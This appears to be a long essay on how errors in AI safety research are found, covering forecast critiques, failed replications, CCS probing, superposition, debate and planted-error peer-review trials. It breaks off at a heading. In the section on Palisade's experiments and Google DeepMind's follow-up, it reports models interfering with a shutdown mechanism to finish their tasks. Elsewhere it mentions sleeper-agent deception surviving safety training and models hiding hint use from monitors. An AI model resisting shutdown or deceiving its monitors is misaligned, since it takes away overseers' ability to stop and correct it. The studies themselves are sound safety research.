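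The forecasters rejected the broader criticism. They wrote that more testing against data would be good but wasn't feasible for a model that included every important factor. Lifland had put the probability of superexponential growth at 45 per cent and still found it plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He conceded that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. titotal had also complained that the forecasters simply guessed the highest score AI would reach on RE-Bench, and had shown that an unrestricted fit put the ceiling near current scores. Lifland replied convincingly that this fit levelled off at 0.5, although people had already written solutions that scored 1.0.

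The reply didn't discuss the research bonus in any detail. It first said that the critique would not significantly change the authors' median date, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that the critique plausibly might.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter wrote that if you choose both the curve and its settings by intuition, you might as well draw the graph by hand. Another defended the model as a sanity check on beliefs the authors held for other reasons. The first replied that this was a weak check, since titotal had drawn six curves that arguably fitted the data and gave dates ranging from within a year to never. The authors took their model seriously enough that Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast to 2028 largely because of it.

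Lifland had put a revised model on the website on 8 June, before the critique appeared, so its later dates were not a response to titotal. It gave the 10 per cent figure a range and often delayed the start of superexponential growth. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, with a 25 to 40 per cent chance of one by the end of 2027. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the previous one, mainly because the group assumed AI would speed up research less before then. This speedup was the part of titotal's critique that the June reply had not addressed.

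### The forecast against events

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, which is about 27-fold growth in 20 months. Any comparison with the forecast is rough, because these horizons are for 50 per cent success and METR had moved to harder tasks. Leaving out the research bonus, steady doubling every 4.5 months predicts 22-fold growth over the same period, and the superexponential curve predicts 48-fold. METR's older trend of doubling every seven months predicts sevenfold growth.

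The central superexponential curve was too fast, especially with the bonus. Titotal calculated that, with the bonus and Jurkovic's settings, it would have reached 250 hours at 80 per cent success by mid-2026. Models hadn't reached 250 hours by November, even at 50 per cent success. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, so a superhuman coder had not arrived.

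But titotal had also objected to starting from the recent pace of progress instead of the long-run trend, because the recent pace could have been a temporary speedup. The forecasters did better on this point, since the fast pace continued. METR now estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

### What readers of the appendix could have seen

Nobody corrected the faults in the drafts sent to reviewers, and the faults remained uncorrected for about two and a half months after publication. People have since argued over whether a journal's referees would have done better.

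A careful reader could have found several of these faults without any code. The 45-month limit follows from the sentence about doublings and a formula taught in school. Sketching the release-delay argument on a graph shows that it fails, and comparing the caption with the appendix reveals the mismatch between 15 and 10 per cent. But someone had to open the code to learn that the RE-Bench curve didn't feed into the simulation, and do a calculation to see how badly the central curve matched the past.

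The assumption that progress would accelerate was not hidden. It was stated in the appendix, with arguments for it. The RE-Bench problem doesn't fit any of the five types of error either. The program did not do what the write-up led people to expect, and anyone who checked only the argument would have missed this.

### When the test decides the score

Experimental papers can have the same problem. In July 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders published a re-examination of earlier work on *circuits*, small sets of a neural network's parts thought to do a particular job. One well-known circuit is in GPT-2, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In 2022 a team traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. On their own, these heads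 kept about 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name.

A figure like this measures *faithfulness*, or how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. To calculate it, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and see what the circuit can still do. But they can disable a component in several ways, such as setting its output to zero or replacing it with its average output on similar sentences. They can also disable only certain connections between components instead of whole components.

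Miller and his co-authors reimplemented these tests and found that the scores depended heavily on such choices. In the GPT-2 example, replacement values taken from other sentences about people giving things to each other still carry the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to select which name. If the values are zero, the circuit may also have to produce that information itself. These are different tasks, so a circuit can do well on one and badly on the other.

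The 87 per cent figure applied to one particular test. The 2022 paper explained how the team had disabled the other components, but not how much the score would change under another method. The meaning of "faithful" depended on the details of each experiment, so the term was close to undefined. The 2024 paper asked researchers to state more precisely what they were claiming about a circuit, and was accompanied by a software library that runs many versions of the test. In 2025 another group published a benchmark with common tasks and scoring rules for circuits, which makes scores easier to compare but doesn't settle which test is right.

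In a LessWrong thread about replication, one of the 2024 authors said such checks are rare because writing an experiment again from scratch takes a long time and brings little reward. Doing so is more likely to expose bugs and poor design choices than running released code, which usually reproduces the original numbers, including any errors caused by bugs. The author had rewritten the experiment mostly because the library needed it, and suspected that many AI safety papers have important bugs that nobody notices.

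### An unnamed paper with over 100 karma

In late 2025, zroe1 reported in *zroe1's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread for short notes, that they and their colleagues were struggling to replicate several well-received safety papers. One had over 100 karma, but zroe1 had found it "mostly false" and said its good-looking statistics depended on a very specific evaluation setup. zroe1 thought a junior researcher could usually find out how solid a paper was in 10 to 25 hours.

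This account comes from one person, who did not name the paper and had not contacted its authors. They said a fair public explanation would take about ten more hours of work, and were 98 per cent confident that they would still stand by the claim afterwards. One reader complained that without examples the post was indistinguishable from noise. An experienced researcher warned that a result that appears only if you get certain undocumented details right is easy to confuse with a false one. The estimate of 10 to 25 hours may also be low, since another team that had tried to build on a paper about language models learning to mislead people said that checking it had taken them far longer.

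Someone who had worked on two prominent safety papers commented, agreeing that many papers don't replicate well. Their main example was one of those two papers, Hubinger's experiment in which planted deceptive behaviour survived safety training. Many follow-up experiments had not reproduced that persistence, and the commenter didn't fully understand why. The original models were closed, so readers couldn't check the example by testing them directly. By November 2026 the comment had 142 karma, which probably reflects how many people also suspected that papers don't replicate well.

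### A team to repeat safety papers

Several readers offered money for a replication group, and in January 2026 *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* set out a plan for one. The team would first build each experiment from scratch, following the paper exactly, and then look for anything odd. It would check whether the effect survives a statistical test, whether it appears in more than one family of models, whether the paper includes a sensible baseline, and whether the code has limitations that the paper leaves out. A careful reader can often tell from the paper alone whether the effect appears in more than one family of models, and can see whether there is a baseline at all. The rest usually requires the data or the code.

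According to the plan, comments can't do this job because they work only if outsiders study a paper closely enough to confirm its findings and its authors are willing to revise it. An author with 50 papers can't reasonably answer every objection to all of them. The team would choose papers by how influential and recent they are, how much other research depends on them, how likely they seem to fail, and the cost of repeating them. Where the team and a paper's authors couldn't agree, the team would attach the authors' comments.

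The plan's author expected most papers to hold up, with at most a couple of very minor problems, and warned that a team told to find bad papers will label papers bad even when they aren't. A replication may also fail because the replicator made a mistake. One commenter asked for a safety paper from the past five years that had misled people for long enough that an early replication would have saved real effort. The reply cited Redwood Research's work on training a model to avoid rare but serious failures. The researchers themselves had later said that parts of their write-up were misleading. This shows that the write-up needed correcting, but not that an outside team would have corrected it sooner.

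The group, now called Second Look Research, ran its first fellowship in the summer of 2026. Its published replications have mostly confirmed the original results. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found that an earlier result about when models hide their use of a hint held across 11 models. However, restricting the test to questions the model could already answer roughly halved one of the rates.

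Another replication confirmed an effect but cast doubt on one interpretation of it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. The word's internal representation was stronger when models were told to think about it, which might suggest that they have some awareness of their own thoughts. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* found the same effect in 14 open models, including one with only 270 million parameters, and no clear trend with size. Its authors suspect that the instruction marks certain words as worth attending to, a mechanism Lindsey had also suggested, but they haven't examined the mechanism directly.

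A third replication found a difference between a paper and its code. Stevinson and colleagues had studied small classifiers that store more features than they have internal dimensions, and measured their accuracy on inputs altered to fool them. The paper described an attack that started from several random points, but the released code left out the random starts. In one setting with twice as many features as dimensions, the paper reported 87 per cent accuracy under attack and the released code produced 97 per cent. The replicators got about 71 per cent using a stronger attack that included the random starts, though they had also trained their models for longer. All three of the paper's main claims held up, but readers could not have told from its description of the attack that the code ran a weaker one.

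### Findings that expire

A failed replication on a new model does not show that the original finding was wrong. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if the trend across models left no more than a fifth of the original effect. Twenty-two findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

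One of the expired findings dates from 2023, when 55 per cent of the references ChatGPT put in short literature reviews were fake. Recent models rarely invent references when given the same prompts, though some still do. The 2023 result was correct for the model tested, but it would be a mistake to cite it today as a fact about language models in general. A reader can often catch that mistake by checking which model the researchers used and when.

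## Experiments that tested what earlier arguments had assumed

A paper's conclusion can be wrong even when a replication confirms every number, if the conclusion depends on something nobody measured. Since 2020, researchers have tested four assumptions behind well-known alignment work: that an answer a model represents consistently is what the model knows, that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, that models resist being switched off because they want to survive, and that an honest debater can point to the flaw in a false argument. The people who relied on these assumptions had stated some of them openly.

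### Whether consistent answers reveal knowledge

A language model trained for raters' approval may learn to say what the raters believe instead of what is true. If the model also represents the truth somewhere in its activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text), researchers might be able to read it there. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do this without giving the method any correct answers. *Contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, works like this:

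1. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two statements is true and the other false.
2. Record the model's activations for both. From each "Yes" version, subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions, and do the same for "No", so that the answer words themselves don't give anything away.
3. Take a *probe*, a small classifier that weights the activations, adds them up and turns the total into a probability. Call its output p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.
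4. Adjust the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also meet that condition, so the second term penalises hedging. The loss is 0.01 for a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for one that gives 0.5 both times, and 1.45 for one that gives 0.9 both times, treating both a statement and its negation as likely.

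Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average 4 per cent more accurate than asking the models directly. Burns and colleagues expected the probe to find truth because they thought few other features in a language model were likely to be consistent in this way.

Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature, such as whether a question has an odd number of letters. Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 when the number is odd, and does the reverse when it is even. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. The loss therefore can't be used to tell this probe from one that has found the truth.

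The proof doesn't establish that CCS will find such features in practice, because the CCS probe can only add up weighted activations, so the model must already represent the feature in a suitable form. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by randomly adding either "banana" or "shed" to film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. CCS then tended to learn which word they had added instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe learned to predict Alice's opinion. Other methods without labels made similar mistakes. They seemed to pick up whatever feature was most prominent.

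Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, commented that he doubted some of these results were possible. To satisfy the loss using the added words, a probe must give a high number for "banana" with "positive" and for "shed" with "negative", and a low number for the other two combinations. No weighted sum of two separate signals can do that. The model would have to compute the combination itself, and there was no obvious reason why it would. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that models do represent such combinations. Marks ran experiments to prove him wrong and reported in January 2024 that Shah was right. Marks's objection was careful and well informed, but it relied on an untested assumption about what models compute.

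Forum users had raised doubts about CCS well before the proof. In a post accompanying the original paper, Burns himself wrote that a model might represent both what it takes to be true and what people would say is true. He hoped there would be only a few such features to tell apart. Farquhar and colleagues cite another forum post, *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*. In March 2023 Fabien Roger reported that random probes reached 75 per cent accuracy on some easy datasets. He also reported that on most datasets he could find more than 20 probes that did about as well as CCS, each using completely different information.

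That May, Scott Emmons pointed out that the paper's own results undermined the usual explanation of why CCS worked. Standard statistical methods, applied to the same pairs of statements without the new loss, had reached 97 and 98 per cent of CCS's accuracy. Emmons needed only to read the paper closely, and the zero-loss proof didn't need an experiment either, since anyone could have derived it from the formula in December 2022. Roger and Emmons published their objections as separate posts, not as comments.

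The experiments added evidence that the problem happens in real models. They also revealed a second assumption, which *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) calls implicit in the original method. Subtracting the averages in step 2 removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and CCS works only if the next most prominent difference is knowledge. The paper proposed grouping similar activations and adjusting each group separately before training the probe. This helps with distractions like "banana", but doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what a character like Alice would say.

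CCS is now mainly of historical interest, but other probes have succeeded by learning from labelled examples. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested probes on models trained to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The best probe learned from labelled pairs of statements. On a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false, it recovered 89 per cent of the performance lost to the false answers. In 2025, Apollo Research trained a probe to detect deception in a Llama model. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses, though Apollo considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

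Developers have since used probes in practice, and Google DeepMind built a set to detect misuse of Gemini. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026 listed monitoring a model's activations as one of the Anthropic team's priorities, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But relying on labels brings back the difficulty Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid. People can label a statement as true only if they know it is, and the hardest cases for alignment are those in which the model has information that people lack.

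### Whether single neurons mix unrelated concepts

Much interpretability research in the early 2020s started from the view that individual neurons are the wrong thing to study. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from its inputs. In a language model, most neurons are in blocks called MLPs. Each of these neurons multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total called the *residual stream*, which later parts of the model use as input.

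In 2020 a team that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata described a *polysemantic* neuron in the image model InceptionV1, one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons was *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. A space with 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has far more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts stored in these directions interfere only slightly if only a few are active at once. Under superposition, each neuron would be involved in many unrelated concepts, so labelling neurons one by one would reveal little.

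Early measurements supported this. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. In its study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most lenient measure.

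Many researchers turned to *sparse autoencoders*, second networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hoped each entry would stand for one concept. Forum commenters pointed out weaknesses early on. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a language model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Most papers reported the loss on a scale that made the damage look small. One reply largely agreed and called a common score misleadingly high. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that researchers didn't know how to evaluate autoencoders, but guessed that they could still be useful.

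In March 2025 Nanda's team published a test of that guess. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. An ordinary probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect on both kinds of request. A probe that used a single entry from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

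Other researchers found that autoencoders could get similar interpretability scores whether they were fitted to trained networks or to networks with random weights. Readable dictionary entries were therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder had recovered what a network had learned.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of MLP blocks, which already mix many neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves, the neuron circuits were about as small and as faithful as the autoencoder circuits. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour.

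In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the original evidence. He re-examined a circuit from the 2020 work in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The team had thought that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but he found that no later neuron read that combination. It was the only circuit of this kind the team had shown, and he knew of no other.

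Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with improvements designed to help deep networks learn. The original's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. The new version had the same size and training data, but 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. This is his strongest evidence about image models, because superposition was supposed to come from a shortage of neurons, and he had not added any.

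For language models, he gave preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so each neuron has two *poles*. About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He argued that many apparently unrelated functions had grown out of one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

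Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with tests on a newer Qwen model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This model contains many sets of neurons, called experts, and sends each word or piece of a word to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that made it fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That is easier than, for example, telling a passage about Colorado from one about Utah. A harder test used descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations word by word, and the simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues acknowledged that some neurons really are polysemantic.

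Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model was active for a question about password cracking and another about the Gospels. It added "John" both times, for the program John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second.

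That neuron is polysemantic by the 2020 standard, because it responds to unrelated subjects, but it does one thing by Shone and Dunlap's standard. Both claims can be true, because the older one was mostly about what makes a neuron fire and theirs is about what it contributes when it fires. The result also depends on whether one counts poles or whole neurons, since a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative has two clean poles but is mixed as a whole. Cammarata said that his percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as "one thing". Part of the dispute is therefore about an undefined term, and further experiments won't settle that part until researchers agree on what they are counting.

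According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

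*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) presented a more specific challenge. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep for each word or piece of a word to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent, the figure Tigges and colleagues had reported. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even a person who understood each of those neurons could still be far from understanding the prediction.

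The study also questioned the original sparsity figure, because Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a shared expert that the Qwen model always uses. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the original rule, although ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 per cent. These results limit the claim that neural networks are sparse, but don't test whether 90 per cent of poles have one job. The researchers promised a labelling study to test that. They asked for criticism, especially from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work. In its first days on LessWrong, the post had 1 karma and no comments.

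*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) proposed a way to reconcile the old theory with the new evidence. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where a model needs to compress information much more, but thinks superposition in the neurons too would create too much interference.

Forum users had already noticed two parts of the problem, an ambiguity and a gap in the evidence. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguished the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things from superposition, which is one possible explanation, and gave three others. In another discussion, a user wrote that they knew of no work identifying superposition, in the exact sense under discussion, in networks of practical use. But these users couldn't have learned from reading that a better-designed InceptionV1 would have clean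 neurons, because nobody had trained one.

### Whether resisting shutdown meant self-preservation

In July 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI systems, reported that some models interfered with a mechanism that would have shut them down before they finished a set of tasks. This could suggest that the models wanted to survive, but that interpretation assumes they understood that they should put shutdown first and chose not to.

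Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested the assumption the same month in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They first read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written during the test, and found that it seemed to treat finishing the tasks as its main goal and shutdown as an obstacle. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model did something, so their next step gives stronger evidence. They told the model that allowing shutdown took priority over completing the tasks and that it could leave some unsolved, and it no longer resisted. The same instructions also eliminated the resistance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. When the researchers removed the conflict and only asked models to shut themselves down, the models complied.

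A strong general drive to survive should have produced at least some resistance under the clearer instructions. The test can't rule out a weak drive that a clear instruction overrides, but it shows that the original behaviour gave little reason to believe in a survival drive, because a model trying to finish its work would have behaved the same way.

Palisade had already tried clearer wording in its original post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. In one version, it asked models to allow shutdown even if they hadn't completed the task. In a later version, it put the key words in capitals and added that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. The post had therefore already made the sensitivity to wording public, and DeepMind added a version that eliminated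 the behaviour in the models it tested. The results may differ because DeepMind's instructions explicitly allowed models to leave problems unsolved.

The Palisade team replied at greater length in a 2026 journal paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, based on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The title now attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, which is close to DeepMind's explanation. But the team maintained that unclear instructions couldn't explain all of the resistance, because some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly told not to.

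Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which sets the rules for a conversation, than when it was in the user's message. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight, so moving the instruction there should have helped if models resisted only because they didn't know which instruction took priority. DeepMind's explanation doesn't predict this result, but neither does a desire to survive.

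Some commenters thought the two teams were arguing about the wrong question. A commenter under DeepMind's follow-up wanted to know whether models work out for themselves that something people don't want, such as preventing shutdown, would help them reach a goal. On that view, it hardly matters whether the goal is survival or a list of sums. Someone else distinguished a narrow tendency to resist shutdown because it would interrupt the current task from a general tendency to stay running, and thought the results fitted the narrow tendency but gave little further evidence for the general one. Another objected that the original instructions hadn't been especially ambiguous, since a person told to let someone take their pen during a quiz wouldn't hide it.

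Commenters on Palisade's original post had also questioned what the models' resistance to shutdown meant. One wanted the team to list the competing hypotheses about the models' goals more fully. Another suspected that resisting shutdown to finish a task was a short-sighted form of self-preservation, with no sharp line between the two. Readers could see that several motives might explain the resistance, but they needed new trials to find out which instructions would stop it.

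### Whether an honest debater can find the flaw

People can only judge an AI's answer directly if they understand the question well enough. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. If an argument has two parts, the opponent says which part is wrong, and the debate moves on to that part. After 20 such rounds, the debaters have followed one path through an argument with about a million pieces, and the judge has to check only the last piece.

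Debate works if the honest debater knows which part is wrong at each step. The 2018 paper "AI safety via debate" states as a conjecture that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. In its first experiment, two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing individual pixels to a simple classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. But both programs could see the whole image, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when neither side can find the error.

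By 2020 researchers were testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. The questions included physics problems with counterintuitive answers, and the judges knew less than the debaters. The researchers wanted the honest side to win very reliably, a higher standard than beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin. When a dishonest debater found a trick that worked, the researchers changed the rules and tried again.

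One trick that worked for dishonest debaters was conceptual ambiguity, which meant using a vague term and deciding what it meant only after hearing the objection. The researchers countered this with *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy hasn't heard the objection, so it can't choose a definition to avoid it. Comment threads have no equivalent, although commenters come close when they ask an author to define a term before they criticise the argument.

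In December 2020, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reported another trick that the researchers couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called the *obfuscated arguments* problem. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be able to say only that one of the steps must be wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so sound arguments lose if the judge accepts the objection, and false ones win if the judge rejects it.

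Prime numbers illustrate this. Fast tests can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The honest debater knows that the claim is false but not which half contains a factor. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 1,000 such choices, so someone who has to guess each time has almost no chance of finding a factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debates have to break arguments up like this because a computation short enough for an AI to carry out can be impossibly long when written out in steps a person can judge.

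Gillen and Harwood were briefly in a similar position with the resampling theorem, but its proof had only three main steps to check. A commenter who knows that the conclusion of a 10,000-word post is false may not be able to find the error, and saying only that there must be one rarely persuades an author.

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate*, which doesn't require the honest side to locate the error:

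1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate repeats with that smaller claim until it reaches something the judge can check.

In the prime number example, the estimator gives each half a 50 per cent chance of containing no factor. The dishonest prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't tell which estimate to attack. If it keeps saying the estimates are too low, the debate eventually reaches the claim that a particular number isn't a factor. The estimator has given that claim a probability extremely close to 1, so the prover gains almost nothing when it turns out to be true.

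The same defence can work against an honest prover. If the number really is prime, a dishonest estimator can still give each half 50 per cent, and the honest prover will also have gained almost nothing by the end of the debate. The proposal therefore depends on a *stability* assumption, which roughly requires the honest prover to have an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. Such arguments exist for prime numbers, because mathematicians can prove that a number is prime in far fewer steps than it takes to check every possible factor. Irving and his colleagues proved that, under the stability assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

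Forum readers disagreed about how much this settled. One commenter thought it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Someone replied that the problem should now affect only *completeness* (whether an honest prover can establish every true answer), not *soundness* (whether a dishonest one can win with a false answer). They asked whether the commenter's remaining worry was that the proof shows only that an efficient estimator exists, which may be of little practical use. They also expected language models to carry over some of what they learn on checkable questions to vaguer ones, so the value of debate would depend on how much effort it takes to make that transfer more reliable. Researchers will have to measure this, because it depends on how real systems behave in training.

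## Tests of what readers can detect and predict

Researchers can measure how many errors readers miss by planting errors in a manuscript, sending it to reviewers and counting how many they report. This number can't be worked out from documented corrections. Other researchers have compared people who read a program with people who run it, or asked experts to predict results they hadn't seen. None of these studies tested forum commenters, who choose what to read and can stop whenever they like.

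### Errors planted for human reviewers

Several of the largest tests come from medicine. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had accepted, added eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found.

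The same year, William Baxt and colleagues sent an emergency medicine journal's reviewers an invented report of a drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68 per cent of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. They could have seen this by comparing those two parts of the manuscript.

Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2008, asking 607 BMJ reviewers to assess three reports of randomised trials, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each report. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors in each report. They most often caught biased randomisation, a method of assigning patients to treatments that favours one group. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who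 recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others. Many reviewers therefore missed this error, even though anyone who reviews clinical trials knows to check how the patients were assigned.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) puts the overall catch rate in such trials at between a quarter and a third. Reviewers are worse at noticing omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* reports that they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real randomised trials.

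General training doesn't seem to improve peer review much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a lot between trials. A checklist may work better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with training and a checklist detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. Reviewers can use a checklist to notice when something that should be in the paper is missing. Nobody has a comparable checklist for philosophical arguments about future AI systems.

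Computer scientists have run fewer experiments of this kind. In NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), a set of conference talks, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University described one that took place at a leading AI conference between 2022 and 2024. His team wrote a paper and made three versions of it, each with one major error in the main text, in a result that the paper presented as a key contribution. The conference's ordinary review process produced 79 reviews. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites Shah's survey of such experiments for the finding that expert reviewers can miss major errors and still recommend a flawed paper for acceptance. Shah warned that his experiment's result might not generalise. An experiment with three errors in one paper can show that experts miss serious mistakes, but not which types they miss most.

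The medical trials don't settle that either, because their errors mostly broke rules specific to clinical trials and don't match the five types of error in alignment arguments. They do suggest that readers can miss an error even when all the evidence for it is on the page.

These catch rates are harder to apply to a comment thread. Reviewers in the trials had agreed to review a manuscript that someone else had picked. In one BMJ trial, they spent a little under two hours on it, with or without training. Most people who open a forum post probably spend less, but Gillen and Harwood spent about 20 hours on the resampling proof before they found its flaw.

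The catch rates are also for individual reviewers, while a popular post has many readers. If each reader had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing an error, five readers would all miss it only 17 per cent of the time. But suppose every reader has a 60 per cent chance of noticing half the errors and no chance of noticing the other half. The average catch rate is still 30 per cent, but a thousand readers would find only half the errors. Similarly, adding more readers who didn't know reinforcement learning theory wouldn't have helped catch the error in the bandit post. Forum readers also don't have to report the errors they notice, as reviewers do. Hubinger saw the problem with that post and left no comment.

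Readers then have to decide which objections to believe. In a 2022 experiment that Shah described in the same talk, researchers rated reviews of papers on a seven-point scale. The original reviews averaged 3.73, and versions that Shah's team had padded with useless text averaged 4.29. Authors rated reviews of their own papers more highly when the reviews were positive. If forum readers have the same habits, the votes on a critical comment partly depend on its length and its conclusion.

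### Errors planted for AI reviewers

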